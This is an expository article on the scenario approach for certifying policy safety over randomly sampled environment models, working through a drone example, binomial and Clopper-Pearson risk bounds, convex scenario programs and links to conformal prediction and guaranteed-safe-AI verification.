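# The scenario approach to verifying safety over sampled environment models

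## Policies, environment models and the question the bound answers

The scenario approach uses random samples to make and certify decisions under uncertainty. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed it in control engineering from the mid-2000s onwards. Engineers can use it to assess the safety of a policy, the rule that chooses the actions of a machine or an AI agent, when nobody can describe the surroundings exactly in advance. They draw many environment models at random, each a mathematical or learned description of how the surroundings respond to the policy's actions. (AI researchers often call these "world models".) They then check the policy in every sampled model, and a theorem turns the results into an upper bound on the probability that the policy is unsafe in a newly drawn model. The theorem holds for any distribution of models, so the engineers don't need to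 know the distribution they are sampling from.

Researchers call each sampled model a "scenario", but in driving tests the word means a traffic situation that engineers generate on purpose rather than wait to encounter at random, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes.

### A drone in a valley

In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) use the example of a drone that has to carry a payload from one end of a valley to the other. They divide the air into a grid of cells, some of which contain obstacles. At each step the drone tries to move one cell north, south, east, west, up or down, and the wind pushes it one cell downwind with a probability *p* that depends on the wind speed.

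Such a model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of actions, an initial state and a finite set of states, which for the drone record its position, the current weather and the general wind direction. Its transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π picks an action in each state, and some policies also randomise or take earlier states into account. Fixing the policy determines the probability that the drone ever hits an obstacle. The specification φ requires this probability to be at most 1%.

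The drone's transition probabilities change with the weather from day to day. A parametric MDP writes them as functions of some parameters θ, so that each value of θ gives one ordinary MDP, M[θ]. If the parameters follow a probability distribution P, the family is an uncertain parametric MDP. For the drone, θ is the day's weather and P is the distribution of days, which an engineer might estimate from historical records. Badings and colleagues test a model with 900 random parameters and allow a different policy each day, chosen after the weather is observed. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, use the same drone but give it one policy for all days, perhaps a detour through a less cluttered part of the valley that is needlessly cautious in light wind. Suppose that the engineer has a single policy like this and samples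 1,000 weather models.

Whether the policy is safe depends on the day's weather. Suppose the policy takes the drone past a rock face for five steps, with the wind blowing towards the rock and no other danger. If the drone hits the rock with probability *p* at each step, it crashes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. The crash probability is 0.5% on a day with *p* = 0.1%, so the specification holds, but it rises to 4.9% on a day with *p* = 1%, and the specification fails. The threshold is about *p* = 0.2%. A safe flight on a windy day does not show that the specification holds for that day's model, because the specification limits the probability of a crash, not the outcome of one flight.

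### Risk and confidence

P is the distribution from which the environment models are sampled. The basic theory requires the draws to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that every model comes from the same P and knowing some of the draws gives no information about the others. Seven days in a row would hardly be independent, because one storm can affect several of them. Schnitzer and colleagues compare a draw to taking the drone outside on a new day, in new conditions.

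The risk of the policy is the probability that a newly drawn model violates the specification:

V(π) = P{θ : M[θ] violates φ under π}.

In the rock-face example, V is the probability of a day with *p* above 0.2%. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, call the same quantity the violation probability and note that the engineer uses P both to draw the samples and to measure the risk. The days on which the drone will fly follow a deployment distribution Q, which may differ from P.

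For a very small model it is possible to compute the risk directly. Badings and colleagues do so for a chain with a single parameter *v*, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a requirement that the chain reach a certain state with probability at most 0.13. The requirement holds when *v* lies between 0.13 and 0.525 or between 0.89 and 1. These stretches have a combined length of 0.505, and the risk is therefore 0.495. With hundreds of parameters nobody can map the safe region in this way, and if P is unknown a map would not be enough anyway. Hence the sampling. What the engineer gets from N sampled models is a statement of the form

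Pᴺ{V(π) ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − β,

where Pᴺ is the probability over the draw of all N models, ε is the upper bound on the risk, and β is the confidence parameter, the probability that the draw leads to a false bound. The confidence is 1 − β.

Suppose the engineer chose the policy before drawing the models, and it satisfies the specification in all 1,000. With β = 0.1%, the bound is ε ≈ 0.69%, so we have 99.9% confidence that the drone's crash probability is at most 1% on all but 0.69% of days. Readers easily confuse the three probabilities in that statement.

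The 1% limits the risk from gusts within a single day. If the drone could repeat its flight many times in the same weather, it would crash in at most one flight in a hundred. The 0.69% limits the share of days, represented by weather models weighted by P, on which the crash probability exceeds 1%. On those days it may be 2% or 100%. The 0.1% is β, which limits the probability that the engineer draws a set of models that gives a false bound. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, explain that a random draw can be unrepresentative, and in the worst case could consist of the same instance N times. If a thousand engineers each drew their own 1,000 models and computed a bound, we would expect at most about one of those bounds to be false. β therefore describes the draw of models rather than the chance that tomorrow's flight goes wrong, and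 after the draw this policy's risk is a fixed number that may or may not be below 0.69%.

An operator may care most about the overall chance of a crash on a new day. If the bound holds, that chance is at most ε + (1 − ε) × 1%, or about 1.7%, assuming pessimistically that the drone always crashes on the excluded days.

Much higher confidence requires only a modest increase in ε, because β enters the formulas through its logarithm. In the drone example, lowering β from one in a thousand to one in ten billion raises ε from 0.69% to about 2.3%. Campi and colleagues therefore treat values such as 10⁻¹⁰ as zero for practical purposes. There is also a trade-off between the crash limit and the risk. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.5% can increase the share of days that violate it, but cannot reduce that share. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric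 Markov Decision Processes*, include this trade-off in their optimisation problem by fixing the risk ε and looking for the policy with the highest success probability λ that holds in all but a fraction ε of the models.

The notation varies between papers. Badings and colleagues write β for the confidence itself, a number close to 1, and Schnitzer and colleagues write η for the confidence parameter.

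### One model, every model, or all but a few

Checking the policy in a single known model is easier than answering the engineer's question. Given a model of last Tuesday's weather with every transition probability known, a model checker such as PRISM or Storm (a program that computes whether a specification holds in a model) can determine whether the policy is safe in that model, up to numerical tolerance. The result is only as reliable as the model and applies only to that Tuesday.

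The engineer could instead ask for safety in every model of some set, which is a much stronger requirement. This is the aim of robust methods. In a robust MDP, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) introduces at length, the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a set of plausible ones, and the value of a policy is its worst result over the whole set. A common special case is the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability only as a range. Robust methods need no distribution over the models, so they avoid the risk of choosing a wrong one. When a set of moderate size covers everything that can happen, a guarantee for the whole set is the better one.

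Requiring safety in every environment model is a problem when the set of models is large. Badings and colleagues observe that a drone may cope with most weather while no policy gets it safely through a rare storm. The answer for the full set is then "unsafe", however rare the storm. Intervals add to the problem because their worst case can combine conditions that never occur together. Rickard and colleagues point out that wind may push the drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. Calafiore and Campi give an artificial example of how much a negligible set of cases can change the answer. The task is to find the smallest number *x* that is at least 1,000,000 if a random number between 0 and 1 falls at or below one in a million, and at least 0 otherwise. The number *x* must be 1,000,000 to be right in every case, but it can be 0 if a failure probability of slightly more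 than one in a million is acceptable.

Garatti and Campi (2013) show in *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* why keeping the robust method but trimming the most extreme weather from the set tends to fail. If ten uncertain quantities are spread uniformly over a box, shrinking each side to 70% of its length leaves 0.7¹⁰ of the volume, which is less than 3%. The trimmed set therefore excludes more than 97% of the cases, although excluding a far smaller region, chosen to suit the problem, would often have brought the same improvement.

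The scenario approach checks whether the policy is safe in all but a fraction ε of the models. This fraction is defined by a probability distribution P over the models, and it is hard to say what P means when nobody knows the true frequencies. The approach also places no constraint on what happens in the excluded models. This may not matter much for a drone that can stay on the ground in a storm, provided that someone recognises the storm, but if a system cannot stop, all the harm may occur in the excluded models.

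### Origins in robust control

Requirements that may fail with a small probability are older than the scenario approach. Calafiore and Campi trace these "chance constraints" to work by Abraham Charnes and William Cooper in 1959. Control engineers were slow to adopt them. Robust control grew out of a concern for stability, and Garatti and Campi recall that its practitioners would not accept a probabilistic compromise on it. Another obstacle was that exact optimisation under chance constraints is extremely hard. The worst-case alternative was also hard, because it imposes one constraint for each possible value of the uncertain quantities, usually infinitely many. Many such problems are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm for them is known.

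Calafiore and Campi proposed to draw N of the constraints at random, discard the rest and solve the ordinary convex problem that remains. The solution ignores nearly all of the constraints, but they proved that its risk, averaged over the draw, is at most *n*/(N + 1), where *n* is the number of quantities that the designer can adjust. With two adjustable quantities and 1,000 samples, the average risk is at most about 0.2%. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied the idea to a wide class of NP-hard control problems and showed that they can be solved in polynomial time if one accepts robustness in this weaker sense. Campi and Garatti sharpened the bound on the average risk in 2008.

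*The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) describes how the theory came to relate the complexity of a decision to how well it holds up in unseen cases, after many control scientists had for years seen it as a recipe for choosing a sample size. The samples can now be observations, such as weather records, as well as output from a simulator that the engineer controls. In the developers' most recent account, *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026), the user typically does not know P, and the same data are used both to choose a design and to certify it, without a separate test set.

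### The place of the bound in guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers have since taken up the question. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for highly capable AI systems, because testers may miss serious failures and because testing relies on conditions in use resembling those of the test. They call for quantitative guarantees, which under their Definition 3.1 must be produced by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes, with a proof or a probabilistic bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

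The definition allows the world model to be a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models. Tuesday's MDP is a single model, an interval MDP describes a set, and an uncertain parametric MDP describes a distribution. In the last case, the scenario approach can serve as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a formula for how much a finite run of checks leaves uncovered, and level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. A scenario bound arguably belongs at level 8 rather than level 9, since it is false with probability β.

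Dalrymple and colleagues make two further demands that a theorem about sampling cannot meet. First, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. For the drone, this would mean deciding on both the share of bad days and the crash limit. Second, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to safety, if feasible with a margin on the cautious side. Errors in the world model can easily matter more than sampling errors. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a small probability of being wrong at each step. If that probability is 0.01% and a flight takes 200 steps, the model fails in up to 2% of flights, which is twice the crash probability that the drone's specification permits.

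## Testing a policy that was fixed before the models were drawn

The simplest use of sampled models is an acceptance test. The engineer fixes a policy π and a specification φ, including its 1% crash limit, before drawing any models. Each sampled model then either satisfies φ under π or violates it. Because the models are drawn independently from P, the results behave like tosses of a biased coin that comes up "fail" with probability V(π), the risk. Bounding a coin's bias from N tosses is a classical problem in statistics, and the solution does not depend on how each result is produced.

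The order of events matters because the coin-toss argument holds only for a policy chosen independently of the sampled models. Suppose a policy stores the 1,000 sampled weather models, flies safely when the weather matches one of them, and otherwise flies into the rock face. It passes every test, yet its risk on new days is practically 100%.

### No failures

Suppose that all N models pass and the engineer wants to state that V(π) ≤ ε. If the risk really is at most ε, the statement is true. If the risk is larger than ε, each model passes with probability below 1 − ε, so all N pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The probability of a false statement therefore stays within β if

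(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β,

and the smallest ε that meets this condition is 1 − β^(1/N). With 1,000 passes and β = 10⁻⁵, the risk is at most about 1.15%.

Even when β is small, a large share of the policies that pass can be unsafe. If a manufacturer submitted 100,000 policies, all with a risk just above 1.15%, about one would pass, and any certificate issued would be false.

Solving the condition for N gives the number of models that must all pass:

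N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/β) / ε.

| Risk to certify (ε) | β = 10⁻³ | β = 10⁻⁵ | β = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 688 | 1,146 | 2,292 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 11,508 | 23,015 |
| one in a million | 6.9 million | 11.5 million | 23.0 million |

As before, higher confidence takes relatively few extra models. If 1% of days are bad, every 230 or so additional models cut the chance of sampling no bad days by a factor of ten. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses a β as small as 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 3,666 models for a risk of 1%.

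A small ε requires many draws because the engineer needs enough models to have a good chance of including a bad one. If bad days are ten times rarer, that takes ten times as many draws. A simulator may be able to supply 11.5 million weather models, but collecting that many daily weather records would take about 31,500 years. Plain sampling therefore works much better for risk limits of around 1% or 0.1% than for the very small limits one might want for a catastrophic failure.

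The size of each model has no effect on N, because each check gives a single pass or fail however many states the model has, and the formula contains only N, ε and β. Badings and colleagues point out that the number of transitions and random parameters has no effect either. An engineer who divides the valley into a grid ten times finer needs no additional weather models, though each check will probably take longer.

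### Some failures

Now suppose that k of the N models fail. The upper bound on the risk is the value of ε that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i models out of N. (If all N fail, the bound is 1.) The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the risk is exactly ε. The engineer thus raises ε until a result as good as the observed one would be a fluke of probability β. This is the one-sided form of an interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula for no failures.

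The bound needs no correction for the fact that k is random and the engineer reads it off before computing the bound. Write εₖ for the bound that goes with k failures. If the true risk is *v*, the bound is false when εₖ < *v*. Let k* be the largest k for which this holds. Since εₖ grows with k, the bound is false exactly when there are k* failures or fewer. At a risk of εₖ* that event would have probability β, and at the higher risk *v* it is less likely still. So the probability that the bound is false, counting every possible value of k, is at most β.

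In the drone example with β = 10⁻⁵, one failure in 1,000 raises the bound from 1.15% to about 1.4%, and five failures raise it to about 2.2%. The observed failure rates are only 0.1% and 0.5%, so most of each bound allows for the possibility that the sample contained unusually few failures.

An engineer who requires zero failures will often reject a good policy. A policy with a true risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% to be certified, gets through 1,146 models without a failure only about 32% of the time. If the engineer draws about 2,250 models instead, the bound stays at or below 1% with up to five failures. The same policy then passes about 97% of the time, and the test protects equally well against bad policies.

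Lin and Bansal train a neural network to identify the starting positions from which three cars can avoid colliding, then sample positions from the region that the network marks as safe and simulate the cars from each. Their bound for k failures is the equation above. Accepting some failures increased the volume of the certified region from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share of the region fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. Anyone who compares several regions on the same samples and keeps the best one has to divide β among them, but the total β can be many times 10⁻¹⁶ and still be negligible.

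### Setting the threshold after seeing the results

So far the crash limit has been fixed at 1%. Suppose the engineer computes the actual crash probability in each of the 1,000 models, finds that the highest is 0.8%, and wants to report that figure as the limit instead. The limit now depends on which models were drawn, so the coin-toss argument no longer applies as it stands.

Write s(θ) for the crash probability in the model with parameters θ. Reporting the worst value amounts to solving a small optimisation problem:

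minimise τ subject to s(θᵢ) ≤ τ for i = 1, …, N.

This is a scenario program, an optimisation problem that enforces a requirement on every sampled model. Its only variable is τ, and its solution τ* is the largest of the N values. The general theory bounds such programs in terms of the number of variables, but with one variable a direct argument is enough. Assume that s(θ) has a continuous distribution, and let *q* be the level that it exceeds with probability ε. The fraction of new models with s(θ) above τ* is more than ε only if τ*, and therefore every sampled value, lies below *q*. This happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same expression as before.

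The engineer can therefore state, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, that the crash probability is at most 0.8% on all but 1.15% of days. The original statement about the 1% limit follows, since any day that stays within 0.8% also stays within 1%. The drawback is that the limit depends on the data. If the worst value had been 3%, the bound would still have been valid, but only for a limit of 3%, which is not enough for an operator who needs 1%.

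Theorem 1 of Badings and colleagues is this result. They bound the satisfaction probability F, which is 1 minus the risk. If we write *b* for the confidence, which they call β, the theorem is

Pᴺ{F ≥ (1 − *b*)^(1/N)} ≥ *b*.

With *b* = 1 − β and F = 1 − V, the bound becomes V ≤ 1 − β^(1/N), which holds with confidence 1 − β. Ten draws from the one-parameter chain described earlier illustrate it. The largest of the ten probabilities of reaching the unwanted state is 0.142. At 90% confidence, at least 0.1^(1/10) = 0.794 of all chains have a probability no higher than that, so the risk is at most 0.206. At 99% confidence, the guaranteed share drops to 0.631. A hundred draws would raise the guaranteed shares to 0.977 and 0.955, though the largest probability among them would probably be higher too.

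### A fixed threshold and the factor 1/N

Badings and colleagues' Theorem 2 returns to a threshold λ that the engineer fixes in advance, with k sampled models in violation. In the notation used here, the risk bound solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β/N.

The theorem's bound differs from the binomial bound only in using β/N in place of β. With 20 failures in 100 models, the theorem guarantees a satisfying share of at least 0.654 at 90% confidence, while the binomial bound gives about 0.74.

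The factor comes from the method of proof. Badings and colleagues start from the one-variable scenario program and discard the largest values one at a time, lowering τ with each removal. The theory of discarded samples gives a bound for each number of removals, provided that the engineer chooses the number beforehand. Here the number to remove is the number of failures, which is known only after the tests. The proof therefore assigns each of the N possible numbers an error probability of β/N. These probabilities add up to β, so all N bounds hold together with confidence 1 − β, and the engineer can use the one that matches the observed k.

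This is correct, but it proves more than the question requires. The N bounds concern N different thresholds, one for each value that might be the largest remaining, but the engineer asked only about λ. For that single threshold, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the argument above covers every k at once. The plain bound is therefore valid and always tighter. In the drone example with no failures and β = 10⁻⁵, Theorem 2 would give a risk bound of 1.83% instead of 1.15%. The looser bound is worth accepting when somebody wants to look through all 1,000 crash probabilities before deciding which limit to quote.

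Two of the ten models drawn by Badings and colleagues violate the fixed threshold. At 90% confidence, Theorem 2 then guarantees that the share of models satisfying the threshold is at least 0.388, while the tighter plain bound guarantees at least 0.550. If the threshold is 0.13, as in the earlier calculation, the true share is 0.505, so the plain bound is false for this sample and Theorem 2's bound is true. Two or fewer failures in ten would then occur about 6% of the time, which is within the 10% allowed at 90% confidence.

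An earlier version, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019), put the observed number of failures into a formula meant for a number chosen in advance. Badings and colleagues report that they fixed a technical error in that version, which made the bound slightly more conservative. For a fixed specification, the old bounds were still valid because their formula multiplies the binomial sum by k + 1 and includes one more term, so it always gives a weaker result than the plain binomial bound.

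### The link with conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, a machine-learning method for attaching a margin of error to any predictor, uses the same mathematics. The user trains the predictor on one set of data, then scores how badly it misses on each of N fresh examples. The user sorts the scores, picks one of the largest as a threshold, and expects the next score to fall below it. Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025) remark in *Zono-Conformal Prediction* that conformal prediction and the scenario approach developed largely separately.

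O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that picking the threshold amounts to solving the one-variable scenario program with the *r* largest values discarded. For the drone, the score is the crash probability s(θ) and the threshold is the largest value that remains. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, shows that the risk of this threshold follows exactly a Beta(*r* + 1, N − *r*) distribution for any continuous distribution of the scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method uses only the ranks of the scores, so we can assume the scores are uniform.

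Two guarantees follow from the Beta distribution. The more common one in conformal prediction is about the average risk. A new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability (*r* + 1)/(N + 1). This probability is an average over both the draw of the N models and the new day. If the drone engineer reports the worst of 1,000 values, the average risk is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

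That is far lower than 1.15%, but it is an average over draws, in which low-risk draws offset high-risk ones. An engineer has only one set of 1,000 models and will rely on the resulting threshold every day. The risk of that threshold exceeds 0.1% in about 37% of draws. A user who aims for an average risk of 1% is even more likely to exceed the target. The conformal recipe then reports the tenth largest value, and the actual risk is above 1% in about 46% of draws.

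The other guarantee holds with a stated confidence for the set of models actually drawn, which is the kind of guarantee a safety certificate needs. Vladimir Vovk derived it for split conformal prediction in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and O'Sullivan and colleagues recover it from scenario theory. It uses the same binomial equation, with the number of discarded values *r* replacing *k*. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it implies a bound on the average, while the converse fails.

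The exact binomial sum needs far fewer samples than a common shortcut based on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how little the results vary when failures are rare. For a risk of 1% and β = 5%, the exact formula can give a finite threshold with as few as 299 samples, while the shortcut needs 15,178. At a risk of 0.1%, the figures are 2,995 and about 1.5 million.

Although the equations match, *r* and k play different parts. In conformal prediction the user fixes the number of exceptions and the data determine the threshold, whereas in the acceptance test the engineer fixes the threshold and counts the exceptions. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, show what goes wrong when people confuse the two. If the only scores are pass and fail, a conformal predictor has two relevant answers for the next model,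 "pass" and "pass or fail". The second is always right but gives no information. The predictor can reach its promised confidence by giving that answer often enough, so an answer of "pass" does not by itself certify that the risk is low.

Coppola and Mazo find this mistake in several papers on the safety of control systems, including Lin and Bansal's, and recommend binomial intervals such as Clopper and Pearson's instead. O'Sullivan and colleagues also object that Lin and Bansal choose how many samples to discard after seeing all of them. Both criticisms concern the derivation, but Lin and Bansal's final formula for k failures is the same as the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, so it remains valid for a region they fixed before sampling.

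## Choosing the policy on the sampled models: the convex case

Engineers often use the sampled models to choose the policy as well as to check it. Suppose the drone has eleven flight plans: ten routes across the valley and the option of staying on the ground. Each morning it picks one plan at random, with probabilities (weights) that the engineer can adjust. The engineer looks for the weights that give the shortest average delivery time, counting a day's delay whenever the drone stays on the ground, while keeping the crash probability at or below 1% in each of the 1,000 weather models.

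The chosen mix passes all 1,000 tests because the engineer considered only mixes that pass. The zero-failure bound of 1.15% no longer applies, because a different draw of models would have led to a different mix. The fastest passing mix will typically have a crash probability of exactly 1%, the limit, in a few of the sampled models, so weather slightly worse than in those models can violate the specification. In *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, Crespo, Slagel and Kenny (2024) address the same danger of overfitting when they tune a controller on many sampled systems at once.

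One remedy is to test the finished policy on a fresh batch of models, as Calafiore and Campi suggest. The alternative is to use every model for tuning and raise the risk bound according to how many numbers the engineer can adjust.

### The scenario program

Write *x* for the list of *d* numbers that the engineer can adjust. For the drone *d* is 10, because the eleven weights add up to 1 and any ten of them determine the last. Let X(θ) be the set of designs that meet the requirement in the model with parameters θ. The scenario program is

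minimise cᵀx subject to x ∈ X(θᵢ) for i = 1, …, N,

where cᵀx is a linear cost such as the average delivery time. The earlier program for the threshold τ is the case *d* = 1.

The theory in this section requires every X(θ) to be convex, meaning that if two designs meet the requirement, so does every design on the straight line between them. The drone's mix satisfies this condition. If plan *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and crashes with probability *s*ⱼ(θ), the mix crashes with probability Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ(θ), so any average of two mixes that stay within 1% also stays within 1%. The crash probability can depend on the weather in any way, because the set only has to be convex in the weights.

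The program must also have a solution, and here it always does, because a design that keeps the drone on the ground never crashes it. If several designs tie for the lowest objective value, we need a fixed rule for choosing one, such as taking the one closest to the origin.

### Support samples

A support sample, usually called a support constraint in the literature, is a sampled model whose removal would change the solution. If *d* = 2 and the cost is height, the solution is the lowest point of a region in the plane, and two boundary lines are enough to determine it. In general there are at most *d* support samples, however many models the engineer draws.

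Calafiore and Campi prove this by contradiction, and Radon's theorem, a standard result in geometry, shortens the argument. Suppose there were *d* + 1 support samples. Removing any one of them would give a solution with a lower objective value that satisfies every constraint except the removed one. We can move each of these *d* + 1 solutions in a straight line towards the original solution until they all have the same objective value, still below the original. By convexity, each point still satisfies every constraint except perhaps its own. The points now lie in a flat space of dimension *d* − 1, so by Radon's theorem we can divide them into two groups such that some weighted average of one group equals a weighted average of the other. At most one point violates any given constraint, so every point in at least one group satisfies it, and by convexity the shared average does too. This average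 therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than the original solution, which is impossible because the original solution is optimal.

Calafiore and Campi proved that the average risk is at most *d*/(N + 1). The bound follows from the limit on support samples. Suppose we draw N + 1 models, set one aside at random and tune the design on the rest. The design can violate the model set aside only if that model is a support sample of the program with all N + 1 models, and at most *d* of them are. For the drone the bound is 10/1,001, or about 1%.

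Calafiore and Campi first used Markov's inequality to convert this average into a statement that holds with a specified confidence. This requires about *d*/(εβ) models, or 100 million for *d* = 10, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵.

### The exact bound

In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a far stronger result. If x* is the solution of a convex scenario program with *d* variables, then

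Pᴺ{V(x*) > ε} ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ε gives the risk bound. The inequality is an equality for "fully supported" problems, which have exactly *d* support samples with probability 1 whenever N is at least *d*. So no smaller bound can hold for all convex problems.

The right-hand side is the same expression as in the acceptance test with *d* − 1 failures. A policy with *d* tuned numbers that passes on every model therefore gets the same bound as a fixed policy that fails on *d* − 1 of them, and each tuned number after the first raises the bound as much as one more failure would. With 1,000 models and β = 10⁻⁵, the bound for the drone's ten numbers is 2.9%.

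### Proof of the bound

The proof is easiest for fully supported problems. Among *m* models, where *m* is at least *d*, exactly *d* are support samples. There are C(*m*, *d*) subsets of *d* models, and each is equally likely to be the set of support samples because the models are independent draws from the same distribution. Each subset therefore has probability 1/C(*m*, *d*).

Apart from cases of probability zero, the support samples are the first *d* models exactly when the solution of the program with those *d* models alone also satisfies the constraints from the other *m* − *d* models. If it does, adding those constraints doesn't change the solution, so none of the other models is a support sample. Conversely, if the first *d* models are the support samples, we can remove the others one by one without changing the solution, so it must satisfy their constraints. If the solution from the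 first *d* models has risk α, it satisfies the constraints from all the others with probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. This is therefore the probability, given those *d* models, that they are the support samples.

The risk α depends on the first *d* models. Let F be its probability distribution. Averaging over F and adding up the C(*m*, *d*) equal probabilities gives the moment equation

C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

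For *m* = *d*, *d* + 1, *d* + 2 and so on, this equation fixes the average of every power of 1 − α. These averages determine a unique distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and F(α) = αᵈ satisfies the equation, so it is the only solution. If an engineer tuned *d* numbers on only *d* models, the risk would therefore be at most α with probability αᵈ, for any problem and any P. With ten numbers and ten models, the risk would exceed 90% in about 65% of draws.

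With N models, the risk of the solution exceeds ε when the *d* support samples give a solution with α > ε and the other N − *d* models accept it. Adding up over all groups of *d* models, and using the density *d*αᵈ⁻¹ that belongs to F, we get

Pᴺ{V(x*) > ε} = C(N, d) ∫ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ · dαᵈ⁻¹ dα, with α running from ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns the integral into the binomial sum. The risk thus follows a Beta(*d*, N − *d* + 1) distribution. Its mean is *d*/(N + 1), so Calafiore and Campi's bound on the average risk is exact for these problems too.

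Many convex problems have fewer than *d* support samples. For these, Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball centred on it and enlarge the ball until it touches *d* constraints. The ball violates every new constraint that its centre violates, so its risk is at least the solution's, and the argument above applies to the ball. In some degenerate cases, such as when several constraints coincide, even the ball has too few support samples. Campi and Garatti then shift each constraint by a small random amount, prove the bound for the shifted problem and let the shifts shrink to zero.

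### What tuning costs

Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 random points in the plane. They draw the strip of smallest vertical width containing all of them, which means choosing three numbers: the slope and height of the centre line, and half the width. With N = 1,650, *d* = 3 and ε = 1%, the binomial sum is about 10⁻⁵, so the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from with confidence about 1 − 10⁻⁵. This figure is exact, since three points almost always determine the strip. For a strip drawn before anyone saw the points, the sum would have a single term, 0.99¹⁶⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Fitting the three numbers to the points therefore makes a false claim of 99% coverage about 156 times as likely.

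The smallest disk around the same points also has three adjustable numbers, two for the centre and one for the radius. But sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter are enough to determine it, so the problem is not fully supported and the true confidence is higher than 1 − 10⁻⁵.

An earlier bound, C(N, *d*)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ, equals 48.4 for the strip, which exceeds 1 and so gives no information about a probability. This bound counts every group of *d* samples without using the distribution αᵈ. The table shows how many models each bound requires at β = 10⁻⁵.

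| Risk to certify (ε) | Fixed policy | Ten adjustable numbers, 2008 theorem | Ten adjustable numbers, earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 225 | 581 | 1,344 |
| 1% | 1,146 | 2,942 | 8,675 |
| 0.5% | 2,297 | 5,895 | 18,943 |

For a risk of 1%, tuning ten numbers takes about 2.6 times as many models as testing a fixed policy. The number of models needed grows roughly in proportion to *d* when *d* is large, and tuning a hundred numbers would take about 15,000 models.

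An engineer with 2,942 models can tune the policy on all of them and always get a risk bound of 1%. The alternative is to tune on 1,796 models and test on the remaining 1,146. If the problem is fully supported, a policy tuned on 1,796 models has an average risk of about 0.56%, and it passes the test without a failure less than 1% of the time. Six failures would be more typical, and the bound would then be about 2.1%. The separate test does better when the solution has far fewer than *d* support samples, and it doesn't require convexity.

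In 2009 Campi and colleagues applied the theorem to a case in which each sample is a complete model of the system to be controlled. Four uncertain coefficients describe how the system responds to its controls and to a random disturbance. The controller measures the disturbance and counteracts it with two adjustable gains. In every sampled system, the long-run variance of the output is a bowl-shaped function of the gains, so the problem is convex. Campi and colleagues drew 5,206 systems and chose the gains that minimized the largest variance among them, which was 1.16. With β = 10⁻¹⁰, the same gains keep the variance within 1.16 in all but 1% of systems.

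They chose the number of samples with the rule N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*), where *d* = 3 because the variance limit is itself a variable. This rule is easy to calculate but cautious. About 2,900 systems would have been enough according to the binomial sum.

### Discarding samples

A single freak storm among the 1,000 weather models can determine how often the drone flies. If the drone is certain to crash on every route in that storm, the ten routes can have a combined weight of at most 1%, so the drone has to stay on the ground on at least 99% of days. The engineer would like to drop the storm from the program and accept a somewhat higher risk bound.

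Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, show what this costs. Suppose the engineer discards *k* of the N models and solves the program with the rest. The risk is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

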